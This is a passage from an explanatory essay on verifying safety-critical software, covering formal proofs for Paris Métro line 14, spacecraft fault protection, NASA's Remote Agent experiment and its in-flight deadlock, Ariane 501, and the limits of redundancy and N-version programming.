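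Formal methods can reduce this problem. According to ter Beek and colleagues, engineers working on later signalling systems in New York and Paris used an extension called Event-B to model the whole railway, including the trains and equipment around the software. Formalizing informal arguments often exposed unwritten assumptions, but people still have to decide whether those assumptions are true.

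Matra's engineers kept the program general by putting the layout of the line, the characteristics of the trains and similar details into data files. Boulanger and Gallardo give a total of 150,000 lines of Ada for code and data, which suggests that more than 60,000 lines were data. The proof assumed that the data had certain properties, so the data needed separate treatment. If a file gave the wrong position for a set of points, a correct program could send a train into danger.

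To check these files, RATP used a tool that reconstructed the track description from the generated data, and engineers compared the result with the original description. This alone revealed "a great many errors". A second tool tested the data against safety rules, case by case. It flagged real problems, as well as some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

Such checks later became a major use of formal methods. Lecomte and colleagues describe projects in which people compared 100,000 items of data with 1,000 rules by hand. This usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing as engineers altered the track or replaced design figures with real ones. Once engineers had written the rules in B's mathematical language, a computer could check the data against them in minutes.

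The B method also did little to verify timing. It suited code that ran in a fixed sequence without interruptions, and did not cover the operating system or other low-level software. SACEM's engineers had to check timing by simulation. A correct command to brake can still be dangerous if it arrives two seconds late, because a train at 80 km/h travels about 44 metres in that time.

### What counts as a proof?

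The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined disputes over computer proofs in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Mathematicians usually accept a proof because colleagues have read it and found it convincing. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that colleagues would never check proofs about programs this way, because the proofs were too long and dull for anyone to want to read. Supporters of formal proof replied that a machine could check every step.

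British government researchers designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses and promoted it as mathematically proved. Critics objected that formal proof covered only part of the path from the specification to the circuit. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence over these claims. The company went out of business before the case could be heard, so no court ruled on what "proved" meant.

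Nobody could read line 14's 27,800 proofs with the care that mathematicians give to an important theorem, so confidence in them depended largely on the proof tool, Atelier B. Lecomte and colleagues note that its developers did not use formal methods to build it. Engineers can also add mathematical rules to help the tool, but a single false rule could make a false lemma look true. In one typical train protection project, they added 3,000 rules. The tool could prove 85% of these, and people had to prove the rest by hand.

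RATP later reduced its dependence on any one tool. In a project that Chartier described in 2007, engineers wanted to prove that a set of interlocking rules was safe. Two different translators converted the rules into the language of the proof tool, which had to prove that the two translations were equivalent. The tool also recorded each proof in a log, which a separate program checked. The checker only has to confirm that each recorded step is valid, which is much simpler than finding the proof, so engineers need to trust less code.

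## How do spacecraft manage when help is minutes or hours away?

Radio signals travel about 18 million kilometres a minute. Controllers on Earth therefore learn of a fault on a distant probe only after a delay, and their commands take just as long to arrive.

| Planet | One-way delay | Shortest time from a fault to the arrival of a command |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33–54 minutes | 1.1–1.8 hours |
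| Saturn | 66–92 minutes | 2.2–3.1 hours |
| Neptune | 4.0–4.3 hours | 8.0–8.7 hours |

The last column excludes the time controllers take to respond. They may be out of contact with the spacecraft when the fault occurs, and to find the cause they have to compare hundreds of measurements with old records and design documents. Some faults must be handled before a signal could even reach Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017. If a valve had stuck open after raising the pressure in the fuel tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

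### Monitors, responses and safe mode

Fault protection is the software that detects and responds to such faults on board. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Cassini, tried to limit how much of it a spacecraft needed. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the practice on Cassini and three earlier missions, including Voyager. Engineers put a response on board only if controllers could not practically provide it, or if the fault needed action within two weeks. They left the rest, including the diagnosis, to people on Earth.

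A monitor compares a measurement, such as a temperature, with a limit. Many monitors respond only after several bad readings in a row. If a monitor reads a sensor once a second and one reading in 1,000 is wrong at random, responding to single readings would cause about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three bad readings in a row would reduce this to about one every 32 years, but delay the response by two seconds. However, a broken sensor can give the same wrong reading every second. JPL therefore required a second, independent measurement where a false alarm would have severe effects, such as an irreversible switch to backup equipment.

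The software tries milder responses first and moves to more severe ones if those fail. For example, it might reset a device, then switch to its spare, and only then put the whole spacecraft into safe mode.

In safe mode, the spacecraft cancels its planned activities, switches off all non-essential equipment and turns to an angle that keeps its temperature safe. A solar-powered probe points its panels at the Sun. The spacecraft also switches to a broad-beam antenna, which needs less precise aiming but carries less data. It then reports its condition and waits. It must be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. If it cannot meet every requirement at once, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then transmitting. Receiving ranks above transmitting because controllers can still try to repair a probe that receives their commands but cannot reply.

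Safe mode depends on a working computer and radio, so JPL added separate responses for losing either. If the voltage drops, the power system disconnects non-essential equipment before the computer loses its memory. If no command arrives for a long time, the radio link may have failed, so the software tries other ways of restoring it. Most responses stop after their last step, but this one repeats until a command gets through.

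Cassini entered safe mode twice in its first six years at Saturn. In September 2007 a power switch turned off and cut its radio transmission. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation* reports that controllers restored communication quickly, but had to hurry because one of the mission's biggest manoeuvres was only days away. In November 2010 a single bit flipped in the main computer, which then missed an important instruction. In *Cassini to resume nominal operations*, Cook (2010) reports that engineers expected normal work to resume on 24 November, about three weeks after the fault. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* warned that Cassini would probably not be fully working for a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan on 11 November, but 53 more Titan flybys were planned. Some science was lost because Cassini stopped, but the mission was not endangered.

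JPL's engineers designed fault protection on the assumption that a second fault would not occur until the spacecraft had finished responding to the first. They usually did not require it to protect against design errors or mistaken commands. Like the Victoria line's signalling, fault protection dealt mainly with broken equipment, so engineers still needed other evidence that the software was correct.

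### When the spacecraft must not stop

Cassini could not have waited for help when it arrived at Saturn. According to Spaceflight Now, it had to slow by about 1,400 miles per hour (2,250 km/h) to enter orbit. Its engine was weak, so the burn took about an hour and a half. Sending a fault report to Earth and getting a reply would have taken more than two hours. If safe mode had stopped the engine for that long, Cassini would have flown past the planet.

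JPL calls such a sequence a critical event. Until the sequence is over, completing it takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. Engineers may disable monitors whose false alarms could interrupt it. If a fault response interrupts the sequence, the software resumes it afterwards, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled until controllers intervene. The spacecraft is therefore fail-safe for most of its voyage and, as far as its engineers can manage, fail-operational for a few hours.

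A landing leaves even less time. When the rover Curiosity reached Mars in August 2012, its signals took 14 minutes to reach Earth, but the descent through the atmosphere lasted about seven. By the time controllers heard that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about seven minutes.

Designing every phase of a mission to continue after faults would have required engineers to analyse far more combinations of events. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that engineers therefore usually built only critical sequences, such as Cassini's arrival, to survive many faults without safe mode. Bernard and Dorais's team, from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted software to work out the responses itself.

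### Goals instead of commands

The team's software, Remote Agent, flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technologies, including an ion engine. The project originally planned to make Remote Agent part of the probe's main flight software, but in March 1997 it adopted software from an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting at most six days.

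Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of commands and when to run them. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as taking navigation pictures for an hour every day and running the engine for no more than 12 hours. Its three programs worked together to achieve these goals.

The planner chose and scheduled activities using a model of the spacecraft that listed what each activity required. For example, running the engine took 2,416 watts and required the probe to keep pointing in one direction, so the camera could not turn towards an asteroid at the same time. The planner added activities to an incomplete plan until it met the goals, and went back to try other choices if it could not continue. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities, but took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the probe's slow computer.

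The executive turned the plan into commands and checked the results. If the camera switched off while the plan needed it on, the executive would turn it back on.

The diagnosis engine, called Livingstone, predicted what the sensors should read after each command. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely faults that would explain them. For example, if the executive turned on the camera and a sensor showed the switch as off, but current was flowing to the camera, the sensor would probably be at fault and the camera could keep working. Livingstone could sometimes recommend a recovery without an exact diagnosis. In one test case, it determined only that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed, so it recommended a way of steering that would work whichever valve it was.

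If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in standby mode and requested a new plan from the planner. Standby mode was similar to safe mode, but the spacecraft could leave it without help from Earth.

Engineers wrote Remote Agent's models by hand instead of training them on data, so they could review each rule. But they did not write the plans, and rules that looked reasonable separately could combine unexpectedly. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that ordinary spacecraft software leaves people to choose a response when something happens, while autonomous software has to contain a response to every combination of events. Tests can cover only a small fraction of those combinations.

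### An off switch and a pyramid of testbeds

The team gave Deep Space 1's managers a reliable way to stop the experiment. A small program in the ordinary flight software carried all messages between Remote Agent and the spacecraft. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, would make this program block the messages and shut Remote Agent down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily take back the spacecraft.

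The off switch also simplified the safety argument. Remote Agent could still harm the spacecraft by using too much memory, computing time or radio capacity, or by sending a bad command before anyone stopped it. Engineers tested the first danger with a script that deliberately used up these resources. For the second, specialists in each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from normal test runs, and a program checked them against the mission's operating rules.

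As with Buran, the engineers ran most tests on cheap simulators and few on realistic equipment. Bernard and colleagues list the totals:

| Testbed | What was real | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Only Remote Agent | Up to 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| "Babybed" and "radbed" | Remote Agent, on a processor like the probe's or of the same type | Up to 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
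| "Papabed" | The processor type and flight software | Real time | 10 |
| "Hotbench" | Also some spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Also some spare flight hardware | Real time | 2 |

The hotbench could run only ten tests in four weeks. The engineers thought results from the simpler testbeds would carry over because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with every testbed. This was a reasonable argument about Remote Agent's decisions but a weaker one about its timing, which could change with the computer and the other software running on it.

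Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues give a lower count of 580 problem reports over two years, and Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, mention only 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. Developers fixed many bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference.

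From January 1999, the team no longer corrected every bug it found. A board of senior members examined each proposed change line by line and rejected 18 of 66. The board became stricter as the flight approached, rejecting six of the last ten. The team no longer had time to repeat every level of testing after each change, as Buran's programmers had done, so it often kept the software it had tested and avoided the conditions that would trigger the bug.

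The planner caused the most concern. The team had tested it assuming that the spacecraft's turns would never take more than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In March 1999 the project also restricted how the experiment could use the camera and engine, so the team replaced its six-day plan with a two-day one. This left less spare time between activities, and the planner sometimes failed to find a solution within its time limit.

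The tests could easily miss such problems because they were chosen to cover every pair of values for the planner's inputs, and some failures depended on three values at once. With three inputs of ten values each, 100 tests can cover every pair but only a tenth of the 1,000 possible combinations. Those tests would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that needs one particular combination of all three values.

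With the flight close, the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, too many to test individually. Engineers identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change, ran 88 tests at, near or between them, and found two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in total, and prepared a procedure in case it did. The 88 tests were more informative than many random ones would have been, but the engineers could choose them only because they understood the model.

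### The deadlock

The team had intended to begin with a 12-hour run using a plan made on the ground. On 6 May an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also needed time to prepare for an asteroid flyby, which left only one week for Remote Agent. Managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run and start with the two-day one. Bernard and colleagues regard this decision as strong evidence of confidence in the software, but it was also a response to a tight schedule, and it removed a step meant to build that confidence.

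Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. The planner soon began searching differently than it had in ground tests, which alarmed the team, but it still produced a correct plan. Engineers later found that the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the testbed's, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Remote Agent went on to handle a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, and it started the engine.

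At 7 a.m. the next day, after about 20 hours, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and other parts of Remote Agent were still running. The engineers collected diagnostic data and, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), halted the experiment by command at 4:10 p.m. The experiment had met about 70% of its objectives.

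Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. One of them used a counter to check for new events and went to sleep if there were none. In flight, a signal arrived after the check but before the task was asleep, so it had no effect. The task then went to sleep waiting for the signal it had just missed, while the other task waited for its reply. The engineers could have prevented this by making the check and the start of the wait a single step that nothing could interrupt.

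The two tasks had gone through the same steps thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The tests specified what happened to the spacecraft but not the exact order in which the computer ran the tasks, so passing a test once did not guarantee that Remote Agent would pass it again.

The team wrote a correction and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, then tested both together overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday the project approved the run but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough. Managers judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure for continuing if it did.

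This estimate was not very reassuring, since it relied on the ground tests that had failed to reveal the deadlock. A better reason for the decision was that another deadlock would have known, mild consequences. Controllers had already seen the executive freeze and had stopped it without harming the spacecraft. A hurried correction might have introduced a fault they did not understand.

In the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, leaving it with incorrect information about the engine. The error did no harm, and Remote Agent completed the rest of its objectives. The team had known that lost messages could cause trouble. Sending the engine's state repeatedly would have solved the problem, but they had considered this unnecessary for a short experiment.

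Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs met 100% of the objectives, which were to demonstrate particular abilities, such as making a new plan after a simulated fault. The runs showed that Remote Agent could control a real spacecraft, but not how reliably it could do so. Two unplanned problems occurred in just over a day of operation.

### A similar error, found two years earlier

In April and May 1997, researchers at Ames had used a model checker called Spin to examine part of the executive. A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a program can reach. It is especially useful for programs with several tasks, because the number of possible orders in which their steps can run grows quickly. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. An ordinary test tries one of them, and the tester usually can't control which.

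The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive to a 500-line model. Spin examined up to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less and found five errors. In one, a task could miss a signal that arrived between checking for events and going to sleep, as later happened in flight. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

The faulty code that flew was in a different part of the executive, and programmers wrote it after the 1997 study had ended. The researchers were evaluating the method and did not have the resources to check the whole program. So although the team had a method that could find this kind of error, and an example of the error, nobody used them to check the new code.

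After the deadlock, the Ames researchers tried to find its cause over a weekend, without help from the flight team. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group wrote a simplified version in Java. On Sunday, Java PathFinder translated this version for Spin, which found the deadlock.

The exercise was not completely blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker, Spin, confirmed a suspicion that people had formed by reading the code. This was still useful, because suspicious code may be harmless, and Spin could show the exact order of events that led to the failure.

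Most of the work in model checking was building the model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks in 1997, compared with about one week for the checking. A simplified model may also leave out the error. Pecheur describes a property that holds for a system of four components but fails for five. Proofs like those for Paris's line 14 can avoid this limit, but they require more work from specialists. Neither method could show that Remote Agent's planner would always find a good plan in time.

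### What later missions adopted

In 2000, Remote Agent's developers described plans to use it on two experimental space planes, a group of spacecraft working together as a telescope, and equipment for making rocket fuel on Mars. Little of this happened as planned. NASA cancelled one of the space planes, the X-34, in 2001.

Later missions used some of the ideas. A descendant of the planner helped staff on Earth schedule the work of the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which reached Mars in 2004, but the staff reviewed and edited the schedules before sending commands. Software aboard the satellite Earth Observing-1 used a different planner to choose and schedule observations for more than a decade. Most deep-space missions kept the older arrangement, in which people send sequences of commands and fault protection stops the spacecraft if something goes wrong. A later section describes rover drives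 planned by a language model.

Model checking became more established after the deadlock, though not solely because of it, since JPL had already used Spin on part of Cassini's software. By the time of Curiosity, model checking was one of several routine checks. That mission used more code than all earlier Mars missions combined and ran 120 tasks in parallel, so there were many opportunities for timing errors.

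The Curiosity team began by studying software failures on earlier missions and writing rules to prevent similar ones. It applied 31 rules to all the flight software. For example, programmers had to set a fixed limit on how many times any loop could repeat, so that a program could not get stuck in one. The team left out rules about style and chose ones that a computer could check, because people are poor at searching millions of lines of code for the same small mistakes.

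At least 2% of Curiosity's code had to be assertions, statements that must be true when the program reaches them. One might state that a tank's pressure is not negative. Earlier missions had switched assertions off after testing, but Curiosity's stayed on during the flight. If one was false, the spacecraft would normally go into safe mode, so fault protection could catch some design errors as well as broken equipment.

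Every night, four programs analysed the code for likely mistakes, and their findings overlapped surprisingly little. Between 2008 and 2012, the team held 145 code reviews that covered about 30,000 reports from these programs and 10,000 comments from colleagues. About 84% of the reports and comments led to changes. Programmers who rejected a comment or report were overruled in the final review a third of the time.

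The team used Spin to check critical parts of the software, including the program that decided which of two computers would take control at start-up. A tool could now build the model automatically for some code, but engineers still built models of larger parts by hand. For example, they wrote a 1,600-line model of a 45,000-line data-management program. They rechecked the file system after every change and often found new errors. No one had rechecked Remote Agent's executive in this way when programmers added the code that caused the deadlock.

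Curiosity used two computers for its landing, a main one and a backup. The team wrote a simpler landing program for the backup, because a copy of the main program would have contained the same mistakes. If the main computer had failed during the descent, the backup would have taken over and finished the landing with the simpler program. The main computer worked throughout, so the landing did not test the backup program or the switch to it.

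## How much safety does redundancy buy?

In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann considered how to get reliable results from a computer made of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result, which could make the whole more reliable than any of its parts. Downer (2009), a sociologist of technology, argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy also let engineers calculate levels of reliability far beyond what they could test. If each channel fails once in 10,000 uses, engineers can calculate that two should fail together once in 100 million, without running 100 million tests. But this calculation is correct only if the channels fail independently.

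### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three channels vote, and each has a probability p of failing during a landing. The majority is wrong if any two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 10⁻⁴, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times better than a single channel. Voting only helps if p is below ½. At ½ the formula gives ½, the same as a single channel, and above that voting increases the risk.

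Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables every channel at once, such as a lightning strike. This adds a risk of 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, which is over 30 times the risk from independent failures.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With 1% common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Majority of three | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Majority of five | 10⁻¹¹ | About 10⁻⁶ |

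Adding two more channels changes the total very little. Engineers would do better to look for shared causes of failure, but it is hard to show that they have found enough of them. To add no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per landing, shared causes could account for only about three in 10,000 channel failures. A channel that fails once per 10,000 landings would take 100 million landings to fail 10,000 times.

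### Comparators, middle values and voters

A redundant system needs a way to combine its channels. If it votes on measurements, it has to tolerate small differences between them, as the VC10's comparators did, because healthy sensors never agree exactly.

Mid-value selection uses the middle of three signals, so that one faulty signal can't distort the result as it would an average. If three altimeters read 14.9, 15.1 and 40 metres, their average is 23.3, and an autopilot using it would begin the flare too late. The middle value, 15.1, is nearly right. A single faulty signal can become the middle one only by falling between two good ones, where it does no harm. If two altimeters are faulty and both read too high, the middle value will be too high as well, but if one reads high and the other low, the middle value is still good.

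The voter, the device that combines the channels, can also fail. If it fails once in a million landings, it adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk, as much as the common causes in the table. Engineers could install several voters, but then something would have to choose between them. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA that concluded some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Designers therefore try to keep them simple. The Trident's triplex autopilot needed no separate voter, because its three motors pushed against each other on the same control.

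Osder (1967), an engineer at the American firm Sperry, reported in *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's* that monitors were commonly more complex than the devices they monitored. A complex monitor has more ways to fail, and its failure can disconnect healthy equipment, so the designers gained safety "at the expense of reliability".

A monitor also has to recognise the fault. Downer describes a Boeing 777 that suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth, Australia, in 2005. An accelerometer had failed. It had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer did not handle correctly.

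### Two healthy units that switched themselves off

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into flight. Its guidance depended on an inertial reference unit, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. A second unit with identical hardware and software was running as a backup.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one line of code. The program tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, so the program reported an error and the unit running it shut down. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The failing unit sent a diagnostic message that the main computer treated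 as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters off.

The code had worked on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values could not become too large. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit met its specification even though it was not suited to the new rocket.

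The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because, on Ariane 4, this had let engineers resume an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more realigning the unit. They had used this feature once, in 1989.

Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if a broken part caused the error, because the backup probably still works. The Board blamed the decision to shut down on a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures", but neither unit was broken. If hardware faults independently had a one in 10,000 chance of disabling each unit, the chance of losing both would be one in 100 million. The conversion error, however, was practically certain to disable the backup along with the first unit, and it would have disabled a third or a tenth copy too. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates,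 and recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

One remedy for mistakes shared between copies is N-version programming, in which several teams each write the program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system then uses the result that most of the programs produce. Some supporters expected the programs to fail independently, and suggested that each would therefore need less testing.

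In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to examine up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions (whether certain points fit inside a circle, for example) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

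The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, which independent failures would have produced less than once in a million cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

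Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but the cosines of 179.9 and 180 degrees differ by less than two millionths, and a computer with limited precision may treat them as equal. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Two of the programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several shared faults.

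Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 1% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. On a hard input, two programs fail together with probability 1% × 1%, or 10⁻⁴. Since 1% of inputs are hard, they fail together on 10⁻⁶ of all inputs, 100 times more often than independence predicts. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a general model of this in 1985. If θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

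probability that two programs both fail = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs will tend to fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never speak to each other.

### The case for diverse software

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual programming by students, not his method. He and his former students argued that the problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

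*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. It adds that the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent. The critics were right that students are not avionics engineers. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that later experiments had much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. But better programmers may make fewer mistakes in the easy parts of a problem and still struggle with the same hard parts.

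A better defence is that voting can be worthwhile even when the programs' failures are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that, in Knight and Leveson's data, an average group of three programs failed 19 times less often than an average single program. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed about 640 times less often.

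The software engineer Les Hatton had used such results to argue that three ordinary programs were a better investment than one excellent one. Littlewood and colleagues thought this was sometimes true but impossible to know in advance. In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated, and tended to be smaller for more reliable programs. An engineer can therefore expect some benefit from diverse programs but cannot put a dependable number on it in a safety calculation.

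*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, though much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times.

### Different computers on Airbus aircraft and the shuttle

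Manufacturers used redundant programs before researchers had settled the argument. In the Airbus A310, an airliner of the early 1980s, two different programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for slow flight. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals and points around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red. In both cases it was enough to detect a fault, because a safe response was available.

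The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, depends on its computers because the pilots' sidesticks have no mechanical connection to the control surfaces. Two computers control the elevators and ailerons, and three computers of a different make, with different processors, control the spoilers and can also move the elevators. Each computer has one part that calculates commands and another, with separately written software, that checks them. If a design error disabled every computer of one type, the other type could still control pitch and roll. As a last resort, the pilots can use the rudder and the tailplane's trim, which have mechanical controls.

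The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four ran the same program, written by IBM, and compared their results. The fifth ran a simpler program from another company, Rockwell, and the crew could switch to it by pressing a button. The backup program protected the shuttle against an error in IBM's program but not against a design fault in the computers. No crew needed the backup in 135 flights.

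The backup computer delayed the space shuttle's first flight. On 10 April 1981 NASA called off the launch because the backup could not synchronise with the other four computers. The cause was a small timing error that had about a one in 67 chance of appearing whenever the computers started up. Nothing had broken, and the shuttle flew two days later. Without a fifth computer to synchronise, the error would not have stopped the launch.

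### Who decides that two channels are independent?

Downer's main criticism is that engineers have to judge independence because they cannot measure it. To make two channels different, they must first decide which differences matter. They could give the channels different wire or different power supplies, or run one on electricity and the other on hydraulics, but they have no test for when the channels are different enough. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating the redundant wiring of the Boeing 747-400. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

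Even well-separated channels share an environment. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted only after the plane descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. People can also introduce the same fault into every channel. On a three-engined Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left the oil seals off all three engines.

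An extra channel can also damage the others. Downer gives an example with deliberately terrible engines. Each has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one engine. With n engines, it is lost if any engine explodes or if all of them fail quietly:

probability of loss = 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ.

| Engines | Probability of losing the aircraft |
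|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

In a simplified example with unreliable engines, adding a second engine makes an aircraft much safer, but each one after that makes it more dangerous, because a failing engine can damage other systems. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would have been with four. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst and cut all three hydraulic systems, a loss the manufacturer had considered impossible.

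The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned against relying on extra guards alone to protect American nuclear sites. An extra guard might be working for the thieves, just as an extra engine might explode. Guards may also pay less attention if they assume someone else is watching, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. Downer sees this overconfidence in the decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA knew the rubber seals in its boosters were a problem, but each had a second seal behind it.

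Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guard forces behave this way. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments call for careful planning but do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards.

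### The engineers' answer

Engineers can make much the same reply to Downer, who accepts that redundancy works and objects mainly to the numbers. They already look for what the channels share, partly because the FAA expects applicants to show independence. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far from land must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Aircraft measure height by air pressure, radio and satellite, because conditions that upset one instrument may not affect the others. Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers likewise find out which mistakes programmers tend to share and design against them, rather than hope that separate teams will make different mistakes.

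None of this measures independence. Downer observes that new airliners still turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict, and credits this to long experience with very similar earlier aircraft. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he contrasts jetliners with nuclear reactors, whose reliability is much harder to know. An entirely new kind of controller has no such history either, so its designers would have to rely more on the calculation.

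Engineers can still calculate the benefit of redundancy honestly by assuming that some failures have a common cause. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel, redundancy reduces the risk by a factor of at most 100, however many channels there are. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each channel would then have to fail no more than once in ten million hours. If three separately written programs achieved the 19-fold improvement in Knight and Leveson's data, each program could fail no more than about once in 50 million hours, and someone would have to demonstrate that reliability.

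## Can testing show that a failure is rare enough?

The obvious way to demonstrate that a program fails no more than once in 50 million hours is to run it and wait. To see how long this takes, suppose that a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, such as a landing, and that one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

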